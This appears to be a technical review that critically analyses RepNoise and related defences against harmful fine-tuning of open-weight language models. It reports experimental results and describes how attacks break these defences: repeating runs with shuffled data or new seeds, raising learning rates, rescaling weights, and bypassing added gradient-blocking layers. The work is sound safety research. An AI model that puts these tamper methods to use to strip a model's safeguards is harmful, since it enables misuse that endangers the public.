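A low score can mean that the model produced broken text rather than refused. When Rosati and colleagues tried more learning rates, the defended model scored 0.00 at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, but they marked its answers as disfluent. The undefended model stayed fluent at both rates and scored 0.72 and 0.77. Both rates fall within the range of the main tests, so some attacks on RepNoise probably fail because the fine-tuning breaks the model.

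The same thing happened when Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Qwen models. They say that very low scores often came from models whose output had completely degraded. One attacked model responded to a question about stealing corn with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". An attacker has no use for such a model, so this still counts as a kind of resistance. But the argument about information predicts slow learning, not a collapse into nonsense.

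High scores can also be misleading. Rosati and colleagues included the Llama model with random weights to see how quickly training from scratch would produce harmful text. After training on 10,000 samples, it scored higher than the undefended Llama 2 in the same attacks. A model trained only on 10,000 short answers can't contain more information about crime than Llama 2, and its English is probably poor. Its score is more likely to reflect wording copied from the training answers.

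Even so, this control gives some indication of how much protection missing features can provide. With 1,000 samples at the two higher learning rates, the undefended model scored about 0.73 and the random one stayed below 0.5, so features learned in pre-training did help the attacker. That advantage had disappeared with 10,000 samples, so by this measure, having no learned features at all delayed the attack by fewer than 10,000 samples. Mutual information in the strict sense doesn't explain even that delay, since both networks should preserve all the information in the prompt.

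### Two RepNoise models and a probe

To test whether RepNoise removes information about harmfulness, Rosati and colleagues gave each model 15,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the whole text and trained a linear probe to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. They trained it on 80 per cent of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

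They first probed an early RepNoise model with β set to 4. The probe was significantly less accurate on that model than on the undefended model or the one trained with the adversarial loss (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²). They concluded that RepNoise removes information about harmfulness and the adversarial loss does not.

An appendix repeats the test on a model with β at 0.001, the setting used for the main results. Averaged over the layers, the probe's accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the undefended model (p = 0.065), a difference of about nine of the 3,000 test examples.

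| Model | Change in probe accuracy | Harmfulness after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.73 |
| RepNoise, β = 4 | significant drop | 0.65 |
| RepNoise, β = 0.001 | −0.003, not significant | 0.12 |

The results are the reverse of what the argument predicts. The β = 4 model lost more information about harmfulness but had little resistance to relearning, while the β = 0.001 model lost almost none and resisted well.

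The paper is inconsistent about whether β weights the ascent loss or the noise loss. Whichever it weights, raising β removed more of the information that the probe can detect but left the model easier to attack. In the appendix on probes, Rosati and colleagues treat β as the ascent weight and suggest that the ascent loss may be important for removing information. If so, the probe provides little evidence that the noise loss removes any.

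Two models are too few to establish a trend. The early model may have differed in other settings, and Rosati and colleagues don't report probes for the other values of β they tried. A β of 4 also worked well for another task, toxic text. The defended model scored 0.07 or less after every attack, while the undefended one scored between 0.40 and 0.74.

Results with β = 4 were mixed in other tests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The undefended model's rating rose from 1.02 to 4.2, and that of a RepNoise model with β = 4 rose from 1.03 to 3.4. When they fine-tuned on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, the RepNoise model's rating rose more, from 1.16 to 2.13, compared with 1.02 to 1.68 for the undefended model.

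### What happens to the information during an attack

The probe did not become more accurate as the model became harmful again, although it should have if an attacker has to restore the information that RepNoise removed. Attacking the undefended model left the probe's accuracy unchanged, and attacking the β = 4 model did not raise it. After an attack on the β = 0.001 model, accuracy fell by another 0.006 (p = 0.0004), twice as much as the defence had lowered it.

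Rosati and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning uses information the model already has. That is plausible for the undefended model but creates a difficulty for the defended ones. The strongest attack on a model with β = 4 brought its harmfulness score to 0.65. If the attacked model they probed was about that harmful (they don't say which attack they used), it became harmful without recovering the information the defence had removed, so the attacker can't have needed it.

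Plots of the last layer's activations support the same conclusion. Rosati and colleagues plotted the activations again after breaking the defence with a higher learning rate. The harmful and harmless samples had largely collapsed together, and the attack had evidently succeeded without restoring the structure that RepNoise removed, at least in the two directions the plots show.

A better test would replace the probe with a new decoder, trained on the frozen activations to predict harmful answers. The probe predicts a yes-or-no label, which carries at most 1 bit, whereas I(Z;Y) concerns the words of the harmful answer. The probe also receives activations from a text that already includes the answer, so it tests whether the activations reveal that an answer is harmful, but an attacker wants a model that can write one. The decoder would estimate the usable information about harmful answers,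 which is closer to I(Z;Y).

A defender also has a reason to keep the information that the probe detects. A model has to recognise a harmful question to refuse it, which is why RepNoise leaves the question's tokens out of the noise loss. A large drop in the probe's accuracy could mean that the defence has damaged the model's ability to refuse. This might help explain why the β = 4 model did worse, though nobody has tested it.

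### Noising without the ascent loss

With the noise loss but without the ascent loss, RepNoise left the model no harder to attack than an undefended one. The noise loss is the part of RepNoise that targets I(X;Z), the quantity in Theorem 1, so it should have provided some resistance by itself if the theorem described what was happening.

(The labels in their table of results read "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent", but the discussion makes sense only if "w/" means "without". Read literally, the labels would give the poor scores to the ascent loss, while the text says that noising alone left the model worse off than no defence.)

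The table below suggests that safety training explains this result more simply than Rosati and colleagues' suggestion that noising had made the representations more minimal. The noising-only model also trained on safe answers to the harmful questions, and a model given only this kind of training did just as badly.

| Training before release | 1,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
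|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Safe answers | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Safe answers and noise loss | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Adding the noise loss to safe answers made practically no difference. The training on safe answers was probably what made these models easier to attack, so there is no need to suppose that noising improved the representations.

Adding the noise loss to the ascent loss lowered the score after the strongest attack from 0.71 to 0.12. But the probe found almost no loss of information in the combined model. This counts against one possible explanation, that the ascent loss directs the noise towards the information an attacker needs. The noise may instead change how the weights respond to training, which a probe of the activations wouldn't detect.

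More noising doesn't reliably give more resistance either. When Rosati and colleagues ran the defence over its data a second time, the score after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.78. The second pass should have removed more information, or at least no less. Rosati and colleagues again suggest that minimality may be responsible.

Using more distinct examples did help. Defences trained on 1,000 examples scored between 0.28 and 0.73 after the six attacks. With 5,000 examples, the score was 0.11 or less after five of the attacks and 0.4 after the other. Two of the low scores were exactly 0.00, which may mean the model was producing broken text. The improvement fits the idea that a defence has to remove information about a wide range of harmful text, but it also fits almost any other account of how the defence works, because most training generalises better with more varied data.

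The appeal to minimality creates a problem for the theory, because Theorem 1 covers only how much information noising removes. If noising can remove either what an attacker needs or details that would have slowed the attacker down, a defender has to know which information was removed.

### The same weights, different results

Resistance also depends heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Rosati and colleagues varied the seed and got these scores.

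| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 samples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Only seed 42, which Rosati and colleagues used for the main results, resisted all three attacks. In another appendix, they contradict the results for seed 17, writing that the defence held at 8 × 10⁻⁵ even when the attacker went through the data three times.

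They chose seed 42 arbitrarily. One sentence describes the seeds as "cherry-picked", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. The other settings came from a search over learning rates, loss weights and numbers of epochs (630 combinations if they tried them all). If they ran that search with seed 42, as their general description implies, the chosen settings may suit that seed better than other seeds.

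Comparing the three seeds could test the argument about information, since the method and settings were otherwise the same. If seed 42 had removed much more information than seeds 7 and 17, that would support the argument, but Rosati and colleagues don't report probes for seeds 7 and 17.

An independent evaluation rules out even this explanation, because it varies only the attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the RepNoise model that Rosati and colleagues had released, using the original code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the attacker's examples, and they ran each attack five times with different seeds.

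Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results without shuffling. With shuffling, the published scores fell within the range they observed, but at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an attack on the undefended model. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating the attack a few times. Five attacks at 26 minutes each take a little over two hours, about as long as the defence took to train.

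All five attacks began from the same weights, so I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) were the same at the start of each. The information left in the released model therefore can't explain why some attacks succeeded and others failed. It could still help predict the average result, but an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

Qi and colleagues also found that a different implementation of the training code or small changes to the attack settings could greatly change the results. They found similar problems with TAR, a defence that first pushes harmful activations towards random vectors and then trains the model against simulated attacks. Changing the random seed was enough to break that defence too. They accept that such defences may still require more effort from attackers in some cases.

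The tests in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* are more favourable to RepNoise. These attacks used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small matrices added to the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful after different numbers of passes through the attacker's data. BECON is the defence the paper introduces.

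| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 43 | 51 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| RepNoise | 13 | 16 | 16 | 43 | 54 | 56 |
| BECON | 1 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 51 | 53 |

RepNoise resisted relearning well for 20 passes and then failed. It was also sensitive to the learning rate, with 10 per cent of answers flagged at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 55 per cent at 10⁻⁴. So the defence can substantially delay some attacks, though not all.

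BECON isn't designed to remove information, but it did better than RepNoise in the shortest attacks and slightly better in the two longest. Removing information is evidently not the only way to get this kind of delay. The largest recent test, by Zloczower and colleagues, can't show how the two approaches compare across many models and attacks. They class RepNoise as one of two defences designed to remove harmful information, and neither was among the six they tested.

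### Recognising harm and knowing how to do it

Two studies from November 2026 show that a probe for harmfulness may reveal little about a model's behaviour. In the first, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked why chat models refuse less after fine-tuning on harmless data. A model might stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but comply anyway.

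They trained linear probes on eight chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. Freezing matters because a newly trained probe could find the same information in a different form. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as before on every fine-tuned model. They scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87 per cent of the time, even for a model that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

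The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer. Harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones there, and the remaining separation was smaller in models that complied more often (correlation −0.87). The probes could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones at this position.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same after harmful fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 harmful examples each, after which the models complied with 97 to 98 per cent of harmful requests about cybersecurity. New probes, trained separately for each model, could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in the later layers. The information was therefore still there, but because the probes were new, it may have changed form.

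These results agree with Rosati and colleagues' finding that attacking the undefended Llama 2 did not change the probe's accuracy. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its recognition of harm intact. A probe that reads only the request may therefore give the same result for a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and one that refuses almost none.

The near-perfect accuracy needs some caution because the harmful and harmless requests in Cao and colleagues' main test came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even before fine-tuning, and they separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat less well afterwards. Cao and colleagues also stress that the model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations.

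Neither study measures harmful capability, meaning whether a model has the information needed to carry out the request. A model could classify a question about nerve agents as dangerous without encoding any of the chemistry, or encode the chemistry but fail to classify an innocently worded question as dangerous. Removing either kind of information could leave the other in place, and a probe for harmfulness detects only the information about whether a request is dangerous.

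Neither study probed a model defended with RepNoise or counted how many steps an attacker needed, so they don't rule out that erasing harmful knowledge would slow relearning. But they make it hard to use a harmfulness probe as evidence that a defence has erased such knowledge.

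## Other explanations of how fast a model relearns

Rosati and colleagues find no theoretical guarantee in any earlier defence, including RepNoise, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026). They explain how fast a model relearns in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change.

### Curvature and the number of steps

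The smoothness constant, L, limits how much the gradient can differ between two settings of the weights, w and w′:

|∇U(w) − ∇U(w′)| ≤ L|w − w′|

U is the loss, as before, and L is an upper bound on its curvature. When L is large, the gradient can change a lot over a short distance, so training has to take small steps. A learning rate of 1/L is safe, but above 2/L training can diverge.

At the safe rate, each step lowers the loss by at least |∇U|²/2L. So while the gradient is longer than some small number ε, every step removes at least ε²/2L. The total fall can't exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the minimum, so the gradient must shrink to ε within 2LΔ/ε² steps. Smoothness also limits Δ to ½Ld², where d is the distance from the released weights to the minimum. Substituting this gives the first bound in the paper:

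k = (Ld/ε)²

The second bound is for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and Nesterov's accelerated method. No method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case rate. With ε now standing for the remaining gap in loss, the number of steps is

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

Doubling either the curvature L or the distance quadruples the first bound. In the second, doubling the distance doubles the steps, while doubling L adds only about 41 per cent. Curvature is still more practical to raise, because a defender can multiply L by thousands without changing the model's outputs. The released weights start close to good solutions, as noted earlier, and moving them far away risks ruining the model. Raising the starting loss carries the same risk, and the steps grow in proportion to Δ only in the worst case, not on a quadratic loss.

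Both bounds give a number of steps that is sufficient, but an attacker may need far fewer. For a single weight with loss ½Lw², where L = 100, d = 10 and ε = 1, the first bound is a million steps, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches the minimum in one. A guarantee for defenders would need an upper bound on the attacker's progress, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in their October 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

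High curvature slows training when it is much higher in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is ½(Lw₁² + w₂²) and the attacker needs to shrink w₂ to a hundredth of its starting value. The steep direction, w₁, limits the learning rate to about 1/L, so w₂ loses only 1/L of its value per step. Shrinking w₂ that far takes about 460 steps if L is 100 and about 46,000 if L is 10,000. Many language models also learn nothing at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶. If a defender can make L so large that training diverges at every higher rate, the attacker has no usable rate.

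### What the two accounts predict

The mutual-information argument attributes slow relearning to how little information the activations contain about harmful text, while the curvature account attributes it to how the loss changes as the weights change. Two models can produce the same output for every prompt and still differ in curvature, so a defender can change one supposed cause without changing the other.

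SpecDef, the defence in the February paper, does this. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) and adds layers that cancel the effect. Rosati and colleagues applied it with a multiplier of 10,000 to a Llama model that had already been through unlearning. Every attack diverged within about 20 steps at all five learning rates they tried. Scores on general benchmarks changed by a point or less, even with a multiplier of a billion.

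| Change to the released model | Mutual-information argument | Curvature account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the weights and keep the outputs | No effect | Slower, if curvature rises far enough | Training diverged at high multipliers |
| Make a layer's activations constant | Slowest possible | Depends on the curvature that remains | Recovery in one step in a constructed example |
| Raise only the loss on harmful text | Slower, if this removes information | Little effect | Gradient ascent failed against strong attacks |

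Curvature doesn't predict every result correctly either. A multiplier of only 10 made an undefended model relearn faster, in 20 steps instead of 100. Rosati and colleagues attribute this to larger gradients, which speed up training while it stays stable. So SpecDef works by making training collapse, and a multiplier too small to do that can help the attacker. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows about such a defence can undo its control of the convergence rate with overhead linear in model size.

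### Relearning hazardous biology

The February paper also compares published defences on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The attacker trained all of a model's weights on 1,020 questions, six at a time, for at most 510 steps, or three passes through the data. Rosati and colleagues stopped a run when the model scored above 60 per cent or when its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. They held out 255 questions for testing and averaged the results over three seeds.

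The table gives the mean number of steps to pass 60 per cent for some of the models. ELM is another unlearning method. GradDiff raises the error on the text to be forgotten while keeping it low elsewhere.

| Model | Starting score | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 0.48 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 0.20 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 0.26 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
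| RepNoise | 0.33 | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 0.23 | not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 0.29 | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 0.41 | – | – | not reached | 126 |

(The table's caption gives the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but an appendix says Llama-3-8B-Instruct.)

At the highest rate, RepNoise raised the number of steps the attacker needed from about 10 to about 33, or from roughly 60 questions to 200. The standard deviation across the three RepNoise runs was 15 steps. The counts appear to go up in tens, so the undefended model may have passed before step 10.

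The models also started from different scores. RepNoise had to gain about 28 percentage points to pass, and the undefended model only 12. Rosati and colleagues reply that every earlier defence reached the target wherever it started, which is true but doesn't make the step counts comparable. Still, the starting score doesn't predict speed well in this table. ELM started lowest but passed fastest of the defended models. GradDiff, which has no noise loss, took longer to pass than RepNoise at every rate where both passed.

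RepNoise did somewhat better on harmful answers from BeaverTails, the kind of data it was designed for. At learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, 60 per cent of its answers counted as harmful after 216 to 63 steps, compared with 96 to 40 for undefended Llama 3.1. RepNoise took roughly twice as many steps, but the comparison probably mixes base models, since the RepNoise model released for this task was a version of Llama 2.

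At the lowest rate, the RepNoise model resisted both attacks to the end. Rosati and colleagues checked whether RepNoise and other earlier defences had unintentionally raised curvature, and found that the singular values of the defended models' weights were almost the same as the undefended model's. In RepNoise's successful runs, the gradient became very small and the loss stopped changing, as if training had reached a flat region of the loss landscape. They then sharpened the landscape with the same small multiplier of 10. RepNoise, which had not passed in 510 steps before, now passed in 26, close to the undefended model's 20.

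A flat loss landscape would explain why a higher learning rate defeats RepNoise so easily. It would also be hard to reconcile with the proof of Theorem 1, which requires a defended model to have large gradients. But the evidence for flatness is indirect, because Rosati and colleagues inferred it from how training behaved.

### Models that never saw the data

The filtered model in the table comes closest to testing perfect removal. It was never trained on the hazardous text, so it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, and the attacker has to teach it the material. If RepNoise erased everything it targeted, a model treated with it should resist about as well as the filtered model.

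In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of those defences, restored none of the filtered knowledge.

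Differences in what the attackers taught help explain the gap between ten thousand steps and 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' attacker used scientific text, while the attacker in the relearning table used questions from the same benchmark as the test. That benchmark is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and for their own tests they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered model passed 60 per cent after about 750 training questions, less than one pass through the set. Some of what it and the other models in the table learned was probably how to take the test.

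The gap between 126 steps and 10 also reflects two different base models. O'Brien and colleagues didn't try to match the best models of that size, and even their unfiltered model learned nothing useful at learning rates below 10⁻⁵. The October paper makes the fairer comparison, between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models. Rosati and colleagues trained both with plain gradient descent on small batches. The filtered model took a median of 150 steps to reach 60 per cent on the training questions, and the unfiltered one took 125. After 293 steps, the filtered model scored 45 per cent on held-out questions and the unfiltered one scored 60 per cent.

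They then rescaled the filtered model's attention weights, as in the earlier example with queries and keys, and it reached the mark in 125 steps and scored 54 per cent on held-out questions. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for the scaling of the weights. That conclusion seems too strong, because they compared a filtered model rescaled to relearn faster with an unfiltered one at its original scale, and an attacker could presumably speed up the unfiltered model too. A gap of six points also remained on the held-out questions, although with three seeds it could be chance.

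Noisy gradients may also be part of the explanation. In the February tests, the filtered model had not passed after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. When Rosati and colleagues averaged each gradient over more examples, it passed in about 200 steps. Depending on how they counted steps, this attack may also have used about ten times as much data.

Other work finds that filtering is more durable than unlearning but still reversible. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore medical ability to a 1.8-billion-parameter model after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by contrast, fine-tuning restored the lost performance on viral proteins with a comparable amount of compute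 in models of up to 3 billion parameters. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored model's rank correlation on held-out viral tests was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER* that a defender can make a model much more resistant to relearning than filtering alone does. If missing information were the whole cause of resistance, filtering should already be close to the limit. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The attacker tried to match an unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters.

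| Defence | Medical task loss before the attack, relative to the unfiltered model | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU left the model with the highest starting loss, but the attacker needed only a fourteenth as many tokens against it as against DETER. This is good evidence that a high starting loss gives little protection by itself. DETER also used more medical text in training than filtering did, so a lack of exposure can't explain its twentyfold advantage. The information argument could still hold if the filter let some medical knowledge through and the ascent steps removed it, which Glarou and Jaggi's measurements don't rule out. The attack still needed only about 0.01 per cent as many tokens as pre-training.

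A much smaller experiment in the October paper gave a similar result. Rosati and colleagues taught a task to BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, and then scrubbed it. The scrubbed model took about 252 steps to relearn the task, compared with 75 for a copy that had never learned it. A network with random weights had slightly more usable information about the answers than the scrubbed model (0.14 against 0.12, in natural-log units), yet it needed more than 1,000 steps to learn the task. Rescaling the attention weights of one scrubbed model cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25 without changing its activations.

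### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues give an explanation that depends less on the geometry of the released weights. A defender designs protection for a limited model of the attacker, such as small changes to the weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing maintains that protection after release, and continued training eventually moves the weights outside the region where the protection applies.

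They tested this with six defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

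"More harmful than at release" includes small increases, and the smallest of the 72 was 0.022. The VAA defence kept the harmfulness score of Zephyr, one of the four models, at or below 0.069 throughout, though that model was less capable from the start. Other attacks succeeded only by damaging the model. For example, at the highest rate, Qwen3 with VAA ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its average score on ordinary benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Each run used a single seed.

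RepNoise is in their classification but wasn't one of the six. The prediction should still apply to it, because the noise loss shapes activations only at the released weights. In the BECON comparison, RepNoise held at first and then failed, as one would expect from this explanation.

### Blocking the gradient

A defence could also leave the information alone and stop the attacker's training signal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, proposed this in August 2026. They add two fixed layers after the last transformer layer. If h is a token's activations, written as a row of numbers, the first layer computes

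(hWhᵀ)h

The bracketed expression is a single number, so the layer only rescales h. Huang and colleagues choose W so that hW is practically zero for a reference set of harmful examples. Every term of this layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient is practically zero for those examples too. The second layer undoes the rescaling, so the model's outputs stay the same.

The algebra alone does not block the gradient. A layer followed by its exact inverse returns its input unchanged, so by the chain rule it also passes the gradient back unchanged. The experiments therefore use an explicit rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever |hW|/|h| falls below a threshold.

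With the rule in place, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are the same as in the original model, but the model learns nothing from a blocked example. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the last five transformer layers of two models on about 100 harmful examples from each of three datasets. The share of harmful requests that succeeded didn't rise in any of the six cases. On JailbreakBench, it stayed at 0.01 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 after the same attack on the undefended model. With RepNoise, the share after the attack was 0.08 for Llama 3.1 and 0.53 for Qwen3-14B, where the undefended model reached 0.55. In three of the six cases, the attacked RepNoise model produced badly degraded text.

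The perfect score overstates how well the gate works, because Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in a reference set that covered the attacker's data. On BeaverTails, that threshold also blocked 21 per cent of safe examples for Qwen and 31 per cent for Llama. Harmful examples unlike those in the reference set can get through the gate, and training on enough of them can break it.

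The defence also relies on a weaker attacker than RepNoise does. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer can protect the added layers, and they exclude attacks that delete, bypass or retrain them, but nothing prevents such attacks in an ordinary open-weight release.
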